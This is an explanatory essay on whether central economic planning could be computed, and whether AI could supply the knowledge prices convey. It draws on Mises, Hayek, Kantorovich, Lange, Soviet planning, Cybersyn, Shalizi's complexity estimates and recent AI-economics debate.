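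### Control of what, and for whom?

For global average temperature, engineers have a strong case for calling this control. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) treats aerosol injection as a standard feedback problem, with satellites measuring the temperatures and particles. Kravitz and colleagues had earlier shown, in simulations that dimmed the Sun directly, that the same controller worked in an entirely different climate model. It needed only a roughly correct estimate of which way the temperature would move and by how much.

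The controller has much less control over the climate as people experience it. Farmers depend on local rain in particular months, which the controller does not measure and cannot adjust separately. A faster computer might find a better compromise, but it would not give the controller more ways to act, and somebody would still have to decide whose rainfall mattered most.

Choosing the target temperature isn't a technical decision, and Kravitz and colleagues wrote that they were "not qualified" to choose the objectives. The controller can be given any achievable target. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) set it to 1.0 °C in one scenario and to 1.37 °C, with a ten-year delay, in another. Countries could easily disagree about which target is best, since a cooler planet might suit India better than Russia.

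If governments inject particles to reach different temperatures, the lowest target prevails unless the others persuade or force the government pursuing it to stop, or deliberately warm the planet in response. Suppose one government aims for 1.5 °C and another for 1.0 °C. At 1.3 °C, the first cuts its injections while the second increases them. The first soon reaches zero and can't remove the other's particles, so the temperature falls to 1.0 °C.

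How likely this is depends on who could afford a fleet and get away with using it. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of global temperature. The major powers are the remaining candidates. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly appear to be pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind. A government that suspected a rival of causing its drought might act long before it had the decades of rainfall records needed to test the accusation.

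## Soviet planning: could the plan have been computed?

A Soviet planner had millions of quantities to set, compared with the climate controller's three, because the plan told each factory what to make, what supplies it would receive and where to send its products. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that planners could never have the facts they needed. But even planners who knew every resource, every production method and the value of every product would still have to finish the calculations before the plan was due.

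Soviet officials, working mostly by hand, computed only a small part of the plan. Today a laptop could work out in seconds how much of each of ten million products a given plan requires. Finding the best plan is much harder, and economists and computer scientists disagree about how much harder.

### A plan as a set of equations

Factories use up one another's products, so a planner can't set their targets separately. Suppose an economy makes only coal and steel. Mining a tonne of coal wears out 0.1 tonnes of steel equipment, and making a tonne of steel burns 0.5 tonnes of coal. The planner wants 900 tonnes of coal and 100 tonnes of steel left over for everyone else. If c and s are the total outputs,

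c = 900 + 0.5s

s = 100 + 0.1c

The solution is c = 1,000 and s = 200. A planner who ordered only 900 tonnes of coal and 100 of steel would run short, because the mines would use 90 tonnes of the steel.

The planner can also reach the answer by repeated correction. In each round, the planner works out what supplies the previous targets require and adds those supplies to the 900 and 100.

| Round | Coal target | Steel target | Coal left over | Steel left over |
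|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 850 | 10 |
| 1 | 950 | 190 | 855 | 95 |
| 2 | 995 | 195 | 897.5 | 95.5 |
| 3 | 997.5 | 199.5 | 897.75 | 99.75 |

Economists call this *input-output analysis*. For n products, the recipes form a table A with n rows and n columns, and the planner has to solve

x = Ax + y

where x lists the total outputs and y lists what should be left over.

### Kantorovich and the best plan

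The equations assume that someone has already chosen y and that each product has only one recipe. In practice a factory can usually make several things in several ways. C4SS, an anarchist think tank, recounts that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich took on a problem of this kind for the plywood industry in 1939. His solution founded *linear programming*, which finds the most valuable set of outputs that the available resources allow:

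maximise v·y, subject to Cy ≤ x and y ≥ 0

Here y now lists the outputs to be chosen, v gives the value of one unit of each output, x lists the available resources, and C shows how much of each resource is needed to make one unit of each output.

For example, suppose a workshop has 100 sheets of plywood and 80 hours of machine time. A door takes two sheets and one hour and is worth 5. A crate takes one sheet and one hour and is worth 3. Making only doors would yield 250, and making only crates 240. The best plan is 20 doors and 60 crates, which yields 280 and uses all the plywood and machine time.

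With one more sheet, the workshop could make 21 doors and 59 crates, worth 282. The *shadow price* of a sheet is therefore 2, the amount by which one more would raise the value of the best plan. The shadow price of a machine hour, calculated the same way, is 1. A manager who knew these two numbers could judge a new product without seeing the whole plan. A stool that takes one sheet and two hours uses resources worth 4, so it is worth making only if its value is higher than 4.

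The method can't supply the values in v. Kantorovich avoided choosing them by fixing the proportions of the outputs, say three nappies to every towel, and maximising the total. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that planners then have to choose the proportions.

### From Barone to Lange

The Italian economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone showed before the First World War that a socialist economy's ideal prices and outputs would satisfy a large set of simultaneous equations. In the 1930s Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve thousands or millions of equations in practice.

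Oskar Lange argued in 1936 that nobody needed to compute the plan. A planning board could set a price for each material and machine, and tell managers to treat these prices as fixed. Managers would choose the cheapest method of production and expand output until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything in surplus, and repeat until supply matched demand.

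Like the climate controller, the board could overshoot if its corrections were too large, but small corrections do not always work either. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf described an economy with only three goods in which prices adjusted in this way keep circling the correct levels and never reach them. Factories would also have to keep working while the prices were still wrong.

In a 1967 essay, Lange admitted that he had assumed "without question" that the prices would settle. He now thought this was no longer a problem, since a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second". His estimate was optimistic. Solving n equations by the standard school method takes about n³/3 multiplications, so a computer doing a million operations a second, which was fast for the time, could solve about 140 equations in one second. The first Soviet input-output model, built around 1960, had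 157 products.

Lange conceded that some economic problems were too large for any computer and that others would cost too much to compute, so planners would have to keep using the market for those. But he thought computers had an advantage in planning long-term investment, because a large investment changes the conditions that current prices reflect. Creating a television industry, for instance, creates the demand for television sets. Lange said a computer could calculate shadow prices for the future economy, which no market had ever done.

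### How Gosplan planned

For each important good, officials at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, drew up a *material balance*, a sheet that listed the good's sources (production, stocks and imports) on one side and its uses on the other. If the two sides didn't match, they changed some of the numbers by hand, rather than solving Barone's equations or Kantorovich's problem. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) describes this calculation as "kind of a trainwreck".

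Gosplan kept balances for roughly 2,000 goods, and other agencies and ministries handled tens of thousands more. The economist Alec Nove, quoted by Shalizi, put the Soviet economy of 1983 at 12 million identifiably different products and nearly 50,000 industrial establishments. That is an average of 6,000 products for each of Gosplan's balances. The total for shoes could balance even if a town had no brown shoes in children's sizes.

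Correcting one balance upset others, because more steel required more coal, which required more steel. Officials usually had time for only one or two rounds of corrections. In the coal and steel example, stopping after one round leaves everyone else 5% short of both goods. Real planners started from last year's figures, which gave them a much better first guess, but they had far more goods to reconcile. They often closed the remaining gaps by telling factories to use less material or cutting supplies to consumer industries. Factory managers made up for the plan's mistakes by hoarding materials and bartering with one another.

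### Glushkov's network and Chile's Cybersyn

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who ran a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network to collect economic data and help draw up the plan. A centre in Moscow would connect to about 200 centres in other cities, and these would connect to as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash, but the government dropped that part early on.

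The Politburo considered the network in 1970. The finance minister opposed it, partly because it would have given power to a rival agency, and the leadership approved only separate computer systems for individual ministries and factories, many of which could not exchange data. The network failed for political and financial reasons before anyone could test whether it could compute a plan. Shalizi quotes an estimate that Glushkov's scheme would have needed a hundred million years of computing, but the estimate comes from *Red Plenty*, a novel by Francis Spufford, so it is weak evidence about the real proposal.

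Chile built a smaller system. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help it run the industries it was nationalising. The project, called Cybersyn, used telex machines to send factories' figures on production, supplies and absences to a computer in Santiago. A program alerted managers when the figures fell outside their normal range. If a factory didn't fix the problem in time, the alert went to a higher level. During a strike by lorry owners in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and to direct the lorries that were still running. The system was incomplete when the military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

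Cybersyn looked for departures from normal and prompted someone to correct them. This was closer to feedback control, and it didn't involve solving equations for the whole economy. Cybersyn's record is therefore weak evidence on whether a computer could calculate a national plan. *Allende's Central Planning Machine*, a Mises Wire article from an institute that campaigns for free markets, nevertheless presents Cybersyn as a sequel to Lange's claim about computers.

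### Seventeen minutes

In *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union* (1993), the economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott argue that the failure of Soviet planning doesn't rule out other methods of planning, because the Soviet method was only one of them and had its own faults. The Soviet collapse had persuaded many economists that planning could not work.

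In work from the same period, they estimated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer would take to solve the input-output equations for 10 million products. They assumed that each calculation took 10 instructions and that the computer performed 200 million instructions a second.

| Method | Calculations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the equations exactly: n³ | 10²¹ | About 1.5 million years |
| Correct a guess 20 times, using the whole table: 20n² | 2 × 10¹⁵ | About 3 years |
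| Correct a guess 20 times, skipping the zeros: 20 × 100n | 2 × 10¹⁰ | About 17 minutes |

The last method is fast because the table is *sparse*, meaning nearly all its entries are zero. A loaf of bread requires flour and electricity but not ball bearings. Cockshott and Cottrell assumed that each product has about 100 direct inputs, so the computer can ignore the other 9,999,900 entries in each product's row.

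They wanted the calculation partly to find the total labour behind each product. If a tonne of coal takes 1 hour of direct work and a tonne of steel takes 9, the totals in the earlier example are 2 hours and 10 hours once the labour in the supplies is included. Planners would then set the price of each consumer good so that the available stock just sold out. If a coat that took 10 hours to make sold for the equivalent of 12 hours' work, they would order more coats in the next plan.

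Cockshott and Cottrell concluded that the Soviet Union had attempted detailed planning before it had adequate computers. Their 2004 preface to *Towards a New Socialism* discusses both computing technology and conservative planning methods as historical failings of socialism. Their own arithmetic suggests that memory was a difficulty as well as processor speed. The BESM-6, a Soviet computer of the late 1960s, did about a million operations a second, so it could have carried out the last calculation in the table in a little over two days. But its main memory held less than a megabyte and the recipes would have filled about 12,000 megabytes, so operators would have had to feed it hundreds of reels of tape 20 times.

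Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, agrees that a computer can solve these equations quickly, but says they only work out the supplies for a plan that someone has already chosen, with one fixed recipe for each product. He calls treating this as the hard part "preposterously optimistic". Cockshott and Cottrell partly answer this by having planners use shop prices to revise what they produce. Choosing recipes is harder. A planner could pick the recipe that takes the least labour, but it might use far more oil, and comparing labour with oil requires a price for each. Linear programming calculates such prices, which are called shadow prices.

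### A thousand years

For the full linear programme, Shalizi's 2012 estimate is far longer than 17 minutes. He used the best general guarantee for *interior-point methods*, a family of algorithms that reach the best plan by moving through the interior of the set of possible plans. With n variables and m constraints, and an answer within ε of the best one, the number of steps is proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

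If m grows along with n, the work grows as n^3.5. Accepting a less precise plan reduces the work only slightly, because ε appears only inside a logarithm.

Shalizi then reasoned as follows.

1. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem with 12 million variables on a desktop computer in a few minutes. To be generous, call it one second.
2. Twelve million products are not enough variables, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With 1,000 locations, the plan needs 12 billion.
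3. A thousand times as many variables take 1,000^3.5, or about 32 billion, times as long. One second becomes about a thousand years.

He adds that setting prices and letting factories decide the rest would not save the planners any work, because no known method computes the shadow prices faster than it computes the plan.

The weak step is the third, which combines a measured time with a worst-case formula. If the formula described ordinary problems, one with 12 million variables and as many constraints would require about 10²⁵ steps, and a 2012 desktop would have needed around five million years to solve it, but it actually took minutes. Real problems are sparse, and solvers take advantage of that, so there is little reason to expect their running time to grow as n^3.5 for larger problems. Shalizi acknowledges that the formula is only an upper limit and that economic problems might have a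 helpful structure. He looks mainly for problems that split into independent parts, and rightly says that an economy does not, since every industry needs labour, but a problem that doesn't split can still be sparse.

### The estimate in 2026

A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second is about ten million times as fast as a 2012 desktop. If Shalizi's calculation could be divided perfectly among its processors, it would take about an hour instead of a thousand years. He warns that such calculations are hard to divide, and at a thousandth of full efficiency it would take about five weeks. These estimates use his generous assumption that the original problem took one second to solve. If it took 200 seconds, the larger calculation would take about a week at full efficiency and 20 years at a thousandth of it.

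Better mathematics also lowers the estimate, at least on paper. Since 2012, theorists have brought the number of steps guaranteed to solve a general linear programme close to the number needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* covers a paper in which OpenAI puts the exact exponent of n for that multiplication at 2.25, though Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* mentions a mathematician's rival claim that it is 2. At 2.25, Shalizi's one second would grow to 65 days. But NDTV notes that OpenAI's result is theoretical and doesn't make computers faster. A full table for 12 billion variables would also have more than 10²⁰ entries, too many to store.

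A more practical approach is to start with a rough plan and its shadow prices and improve both over many rounds, each needing little computation because it uses only the non-zero entries. Google's PDLP program works this way, and a version that runs on many computers has solved problems with 92 billion non-zero entries. A problem with 12 billion variables and 100 inputs for each would have 1.2 trillion, about 13 times as many.

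The table below gives rough times for this method and for Cockshott and Cottrell's. It assumes that reading the numbers from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. The laptop reads 100 billion bytes a second. The cluster reads 10¹⁵ bytes a second, about a hundredth of what 10,000 of the latest AI chips could read in ideal conditions.

| Task | 10 million products, laptop | 12 billion products and places, cluster |
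|---|---|---|
| Work out the supplies for a chosen plan, 20 rounds | 2 seconds | Under a second |
| Find the best plan, if it takes 100,000 rounds | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| Find the best plan, if it takes 10 million rounds | 4 weeks | 4 days |

The first row is fairly reliable. The other two depend on the number of rounds, which varies widely from one problem to another. Nobody has tried a plan for a whole country either. Still, a linear plan of the size Shalizi described no longer looks centuries away. The BESM-6 would have taken about 60 years to run 100,000 rounds for just 10 million products.

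Much of this progress came from better methods. The mathematician Martin Grötschel noted that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, 43 million times faster. The recent boom in AI shows no sign of having quickened the pace. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including two from a related kind of optimisation, and found no clear acceleration.

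The number of steps in every known fast algorithm for general linear programmes depends partly on how many digits the data have. Whether a fast algorithm could avoid this is a famous theoretical question, and Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* that it was still open as of October. The answer hardly matters to a planner, because factories measure quantities such as coal to only a few digits.

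### Time, uncertainty and half a flight

A real plan also has to specify when things happen. Seed that arrives after the sowing season is useless, so the planner needs separate variables for seed in March and seed in June. A five-year plan with weekly dates has 260 times as many variables as a plan for a single period. If the number of rounds stayed the same, the cluster would take 11 days instead of an hour.

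Planning for uncertainty takes even more computation. Suppose each year could turn out in ten different ways, depending on harvests, accidents and world prices. Over five years that makes 100,000 possible histories, and a complete plan would need instructions for each of them. Planners can avoid most of this work by making a rough plan for later years and recalculating every week as news arrives. This is feedback control again, and it requires only a good decision for the coming week. Shalizi likewise thinks that any workable plan needs constant feedback from the people who use its products.

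*Non-convex* production is harder to avoid. A linear programme assumes that if two plans are possible, so is any mixture of them. For example, if a factory could make either 10,000 nappies and 2,000 towels or 2,000 nappies and 10,000 towels, it could also make 6,000 of each. But an airline can't run half a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk. It pays for the crew and most of the fuel whether the plane is full or nearly empty, and steelworks and assembly lines have similar fixed costs. The planner then has to make yes-or-no decisions as well as choose quantities. There are 2^50,000 ways to choose which of 50,000 factories to keep open, a number with more than 15,000 digits.

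Computer scientists know of no algorithm that solves every problem of this kind quickly. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* described as unsolved in December 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that one of its models refuted a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, in October, and that a day later the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve certain logical problems must grow exponentially in the worst case as the problems get larger. The time can grow more slowly than that and still be far too long for a planner.

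However, a planner can use a good plan without proof that it is the best one. Eurasia Review gives the example of a search for the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and by June other researchers had proved that no route could be more than 0.01% shorter. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of 85 years on a single computer, but a planner could have used the route as soon as Helsgaun found it. Economic problems may be harder to approximate, but the example makes the lack of a perfect algorithm a weaker objection than it first appears.

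### Markets have to compute too

Finding the right prices for a market is a hard computational problem, although critics of planning sometimes compare a planner's unfinished calculation with a market that has already solved it. According to *Market equilibrium computation*, an encyclopedia article, Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding even approximate equilibrium prices in a general model of a market is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a reliably fast method of finding it. Later researchers showed that the problem remains this hard even if every consumer wants goods in fixed proportions, such as one left shoe for each right shoe.

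This market problem can be harder than Kantorovich's because a change in prices also changes people's incomes, and therefore what they buy. A planner who has already decided how much each output is worth doesn't have to solve the market problem. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems must take a long time, since such a proof would settle P versus NP. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists OpenAI results as of 7 October, which include a new theorem about PPAD but no fast method for solving PPAD problems.

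Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, concludes that it is implausible to picture a market as an auctioneer who computes one set of prices for everybody. He proposes instead that people meet in small groups and trade whenever they can all gain. This trading always settles down. With A people and N goods, the number of trades between pairs is proportional to A × N², which grows much more slowly than an exponential. But different people pay different prices for the same thing, and the trading changes how wealth is distributed.

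If the number of trades were exactly A × N², 100 million people with 10,000 goods would still need 10¹⁶ trades, or 100 million per person. Real markets never finish the calculation, because tastes and technology change long before then. Their advantage is that everyone computes at once and can use the results before the calculation is complete. A planner's program can also stop early, so the fair comparison is between two unfinished answers. Axtell's formula doesn't show which would be better, because his model covers the exchange of existing goods but not production.

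Planners could copy the market's main advantage by dividing the economy among many processors, each planning one part mostly independently of the rest. Shalizi points out that each processor would then be very much like a firm, and the processors' failures to match supply with demand would be very much like the disorder that planning was supposed to remove. If the processors used prices to coordinate, the planners would have rebuilt a market.

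## An AI planner: could it learn what prices convey?

Even a computer that could solve any planning problem instantly would need data on what resources each place has, how factories can use them, and how much people want each product. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek both argued that a planner couldn't get that data, but for different reasons. Mises thought abolishing the markets for machines and materials would abolish the prices that people need to compare costs. Hayek thought the facts behind prices were scattered among millions of people and changed too quickly to collect.

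Artificial intelligence has weakened Hayek's argument, because computers now record a lot of local knowledge that planners once couldn't get. AI helps much less with facts that don't exist until someone tries something, or with people who gain by hiding what they know.

### Comparing steel with electricity

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a state that owns all the means of production and gives everyone coupons for consumer goods. People would trade what they received. If they generally swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, the state could not sensibly treat a cigar as worth three cigarettes. Money could therefore survive, and consumer goods could have prices. But nobody would buy or sell a mine, a machine or a tonne of steel, so these would have no prices.

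Without such prices, Mises argued, the state could not do *economic calculation*, which means comparing alternative uses of resources in a common unit, such as money, to decide which is worth most. In his example on Econlib, an online library of economics, a city can bring water from far away in an aqueduct or purify the water nearby. It could also make water synthetically in a factory, and the only reason not to is the higher cost. Suppose the aqueduct needs 20,000 tonnes of steel and the purification plant needs 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. A planner can't directly compare tonnes with gigawatt-hours, but can use prices to convert both into money and compare the costs.

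Kantorovich's shadow prices are part of the answer, because they give steel and electricity a value even if nobody trades them. But calculating them requires a list of every resource, production method and use. If the list leaves out a way to purify water with fewer resources, the shadow prices will be wrong, and the planner won't be able to detect the mistake from the calculation. The remaining dispute is whether a planner could compile the list, which is the question Hayek wrote about.

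### What happens when tin becomes scarce

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that anyone who had all the relevant information would face a problem of pure logic, but he denied that any single mind could have it. Experts might hold most scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Many such facts are useless within days. Some of this knowledge is also *tacit*, a later term for what people can use but can't fully put into words, such as how an engine sounds just before it fails.

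Hayek thought this knowledge could not reach a planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality or location. For example, a table may correctly count 500 spare lorries but not show that most of them are in the wrong towns.

He used tin to explain how prices get round the problem. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin, and the price rises from $20 to $30 a kilogram. A cannery that can save a kilogram of tin by spending $25 on a different coating will switch. A solder maker whose best substitute costs $200 will keep buying tin. The tin goes to the firm that would find tin hardest to replace, although neither firm has told anyone its costs or needs to know why tin became scarce. The cannery's switch then raises demand for the coating, and the effects spread through the economy in the same way.

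A planning board of the kind Lange proposed could also raise the price of tin when stocks ran low, so the example doesn't rule out every form of planning. But the board would have to notice each shortage and set a price for every grade in every place. According to the introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek also asked what would stop the board's managers from cheating. To check that a manager had chosen the cheapest method, inspectors would have to work out the cost of every method the manager had rejected.

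Hayek warned planners not to be reassured by steady national totals. The planet's average temperature is steady for physical reasons, whatever individual storms do, but Hayek thought the supply of bread is steady because people keep adjusting, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. He went too far in rejecting the idea that random ups and downs simply cancel out, since if the output of 10,000 independent bakeries each varied by 20%, their total would vary by only 0.2%. But spare bread in one town doesn't relieve a shortage in another until someone moves it. A planner who removed the people who make such adjustments could not rely on totals recorded while they were still at work.

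### Turning local knowledge into data

Much of the knowledge that Hayek thought impossible to record is now recorded. Ships broadcast their positions, and tills log every sale. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes three ways AI extends this. It makes old paper archives and other written records easy to search. It learns unspoken skills from recordings of people at work. And it finds patterns that no person could, for instance in millions of card payments. In the paper's example, Walmart's headquarters can now use sales data to learn things that once only the local shopkeeper knew, such as which stock is surplus or that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream.

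In a 2026 column for the *Financial Times*, Martin Sandbu suggested that AI might therefore undermine the main argument against central planning. *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a hostile reply by Streetwise Professor, quotes his hope that AI could go beyond prices by predicting who wants what, who can produce it, and at what cost.

In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu described the idea that AI could replace markets as a superficial criticism of Hayek. He called it "a very big if" whether AI could do all the collecting and computing that markets do. Even if it could, he argued, the planner would hold dangerous power. Stalin did not lack information when five million Ukrainians starved in the early 1930s, and he used it to take their grain. Hayek was also concerned with how people create information as conditions change, which a system that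 only processes existing information doesn't do.

Some AI developers also agree with Hayek. In a July statement quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines blames the failure of central planning on "the nature of productive knowledge", not on a lack of intelligence.

### When headquarters should take over

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turned the disagreement into a model of who should own and control a business's assets. In the simplest version, a headquarters works with two local managers who each run a café.

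1. The three agree on who will own the cafés.
2. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.
3. They produce, and divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*. This pays each party the average of what it would add if the three joined the business in every possible order. A manager who could earn more alone therefore gets a larger share and has more reason to make the effort.

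Let V be the income that a little more effort by a manager would produce if she worked with headquarters and one café. Coordinating both cafés multiplies this by λ. Without headquarters, she could produce only a fraction α of it. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, her reward for the extra effort is

λV/6 if headquarters owns both cafés

V/6 + αV/2 if each manager owns one

The first is larger when

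λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall above this threshold. If a manager alone could produce a fifth of V, central ownership is certain to be better once coordination adds more than 60%.

The result changes if a café earns nothing without its manager's local knowledge and she can't hand that knowledge over. Owning the second café then gives headquarters nothing extra to offer the first manager, so her reward no longer depends on λ. She earns V/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and more if she owns hers. The managers should therefore own the cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion. But if AI turns their knowledge into data that headquarters can own, each manager's reward depends on λ again and the original condition applies.

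Headquarters also has to be able to use the data. With N managers and enough capacity to coordinate only K of their cafés, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle ten of them needs λ above 12, while one that can handle all 100 needs λ above only 1.2. AI could therefore favour central control by making knowledge transferable and by raising K.

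The model shows what would have to change for Hayek's conclusion to fail, but it doesn't show that a whole economy could do without markets. It assumes that once knowledge can be transferred, headquarters receives it accurately. It also assumes that the value of the output is known, whereas a café learns what its coffee is worth by selling it to people who could go elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list exceptions, including rare situations with little data, unusual tastes, and periods of turbulence when quick local reactions matter most.

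### Planning inside a firm, with prices outside it

Large companies already plan centrally on a large scale. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to schedule when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff decided what and how much each store would stock.

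Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that spend more on information technology tend to grow larger, mostly in sales rather than in staff. These trends fit their model, but they don't show who makes the decisions, because a large chain can leave many choices to its local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit that past trends may not continue as AI improves.

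Walmart's success also doesn't test planning without markets, because Walmart uses market prices for nearly everything it plans. Lorries and warehouses have market prices because other firms want them too, so Walmart can look up what they cost instead of solving Mises's problem itself. It also finds out when its plan is bad, because its customers can go to another shop. Liberty Fund (2022), a publisher that favours free markets, argues that pressure from rivals determines how efficient managers have to be. A state that owned every shop would have no outside prices or rivals.

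Electricity markets show how much a central computer can do when participants still judge their own costs. In the United States, as Streetwise Professor explains, regional operators run auctions in which power companies offer electricity and buyers bid for it, separately for each place and for periods as short as five minutes. A central computer then selects which power stations will run. This closely resembles Lange's planning board, and it works, but the operator doesn't have to guess what it costs to run a power station. The owners submit offers, and their earnings depend on what they submit. Similarly, a ride-hailing company computes fares for a whole city, but each driver decides whether it is worth going out.

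### Costs that nobody knows until someone tries

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that better computers cannot replace competition, because people discover things by competing. In a passage quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), they argue that assuming perfect knowledge and an unchanging economy assumes away the problem that economic calculation exists to solve. A firm, for instance, learns what a new process costs only by running it.

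Even the cost of an old process can vary. Hayek pointed out that two managers with the same equipment can have very different costs, and that keeping costs down takes constant effort. In a planner's table of recipes, the amount of coal listed for a tonne of steel reflects how hard the manager has tried to save coal, as well as the physics of steelmaking. Without rivals, the manager may try less.

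New products are an even harder problem. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu by the Dutch pension investor APG, notes that consumers were not asking for an iPhone in 2006. Demand became visible only after Apple made one. Streetwise Professor adds that an AI cannot learn from market transactions if its own plan has replaced them. A planner that kept shops open could still learn what consumers will pay. For machinery and materials, the last market prices would be a good guide at first, but a worse one each year as technology changed.

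A planner, like a private firm, could run experiments to try to make discoveries. Dapprich and Greenwood's *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* rejects Boettke and Candela's view that technical progress makes no difference to whether planning is feasible. New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* goes further and suggests that digital feedback could become better than market competition at making discoveries. Online services already test thousands of small changes on their users and keep the ones that work.

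However, someone has to choose which experiments to pay for, and it helps if many people choose independently. Suppose an idea is so odd that any one investor has only a 1% chance of backing it. With 1,000 independent investors, the chance that at least one will is

1 − 0.99^1000 = 99.996%

A single planner with the same judgement would back it 1% of the time. The investors would also waste money on many bad ideas. A planner could copy them by funding some projects it expected to fail, but to do that well, it would need to let people it disagreed with spend its money, and accept their failures without taking back control.

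The calculation also supports the second half of Acemoglu's column, which he considered a deeper challenge to Hayek. If a few companies such as Google and Microsoft supply everyone's AI, most people may get their information from the same model. A thousand investors who all ask that model for advice are no longer independent. In the extreme case, where they all make the same decision, the chance that any of them backs the odd idea also falls to 1%. AI could therefore reduce the market's advantage without making a planner any better. Acemoglu proposed regulation to keep information decentralised, although people have often used Hayek's work to argue against regulation.

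### Does an entrepreneur have to be human?

In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli claims that no technology could ever make planning work. The paper divides agents into three kinds. An active agent, such as a speed camera, responds to a fixed trigger. A reactive agent, such as a chess computer, finds its own way to a goal someone else has set. A proactive agent can give itself a new goal, such as leaving the office to walk by a lake. On this account, markets depend on entrepreneurs, who are proactive, while governments and AI systems can only be reactive.

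The description of entrepreneurs is useful because it raises a problem for a planner, who can't collect all the relevant data in advance if people's projects determine which data are relevant. For example, when a trader decides to import copper, traffic in the Suez Canal starts to matter to her, although a list of relevant facts made the day before wouldn't have included it.

Martinelli's conclusion about AI doesn't follow. Martinelli says entrepreneurs set "proxy goals" to make a profit, but an AI agent told to make a profit can also choose such goals. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention an experiment in which Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small shop. The model was able to choose what to sell, but it made some comical choices and failed to make a profit because its judgement was bad. Martinelli simply assumes that human-like AI is impossible, so anyone who thinks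 it is possible has no reason to be reassured or discouraged by the argument.

Even with capable AI entrepreneurs, if a thousand of them wanted the same copper, the planner would have to decide which one should get it. It could let them bid, which would create a market among machines, or it could rank their projects itself and so rely again on a single judgement.

### Managers who exaggerate

Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, stresses that people would also have reasons to mislead the planner, whereas nobody was deliberately hiding the information it has lacked so far. Suppose a factory needs 100 tonnes of steel. If it asks for too little, it will miss its target, but if it asks for too much, someone else bears the cost, so its manager asks for 110 tonnes.

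An AI could catch crude lies by comparing requests with measurements from the factory floor. Catching a manager who could do the same work with 90 tonnes is much harder, because sensors record only what happened, and the saving may depend on an idea that the manager hasn't mentioned or hasn't looked for. Managers have little reason to look if reporting a saving leads to a smaller allocation next year.

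People can also distort any measure that the planner rewards. In the foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, recalls that officials set factories' planned profits as a percentage of their costs. At 10%, a factory would earn 100 roubles by spending 1,000 on a job, or 200 by spending 2,000 on the same job. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* describes a similar problem with consumers, who may respond to a plan by hoarding or bartering goods, making the planner's records of who has what unreliable.

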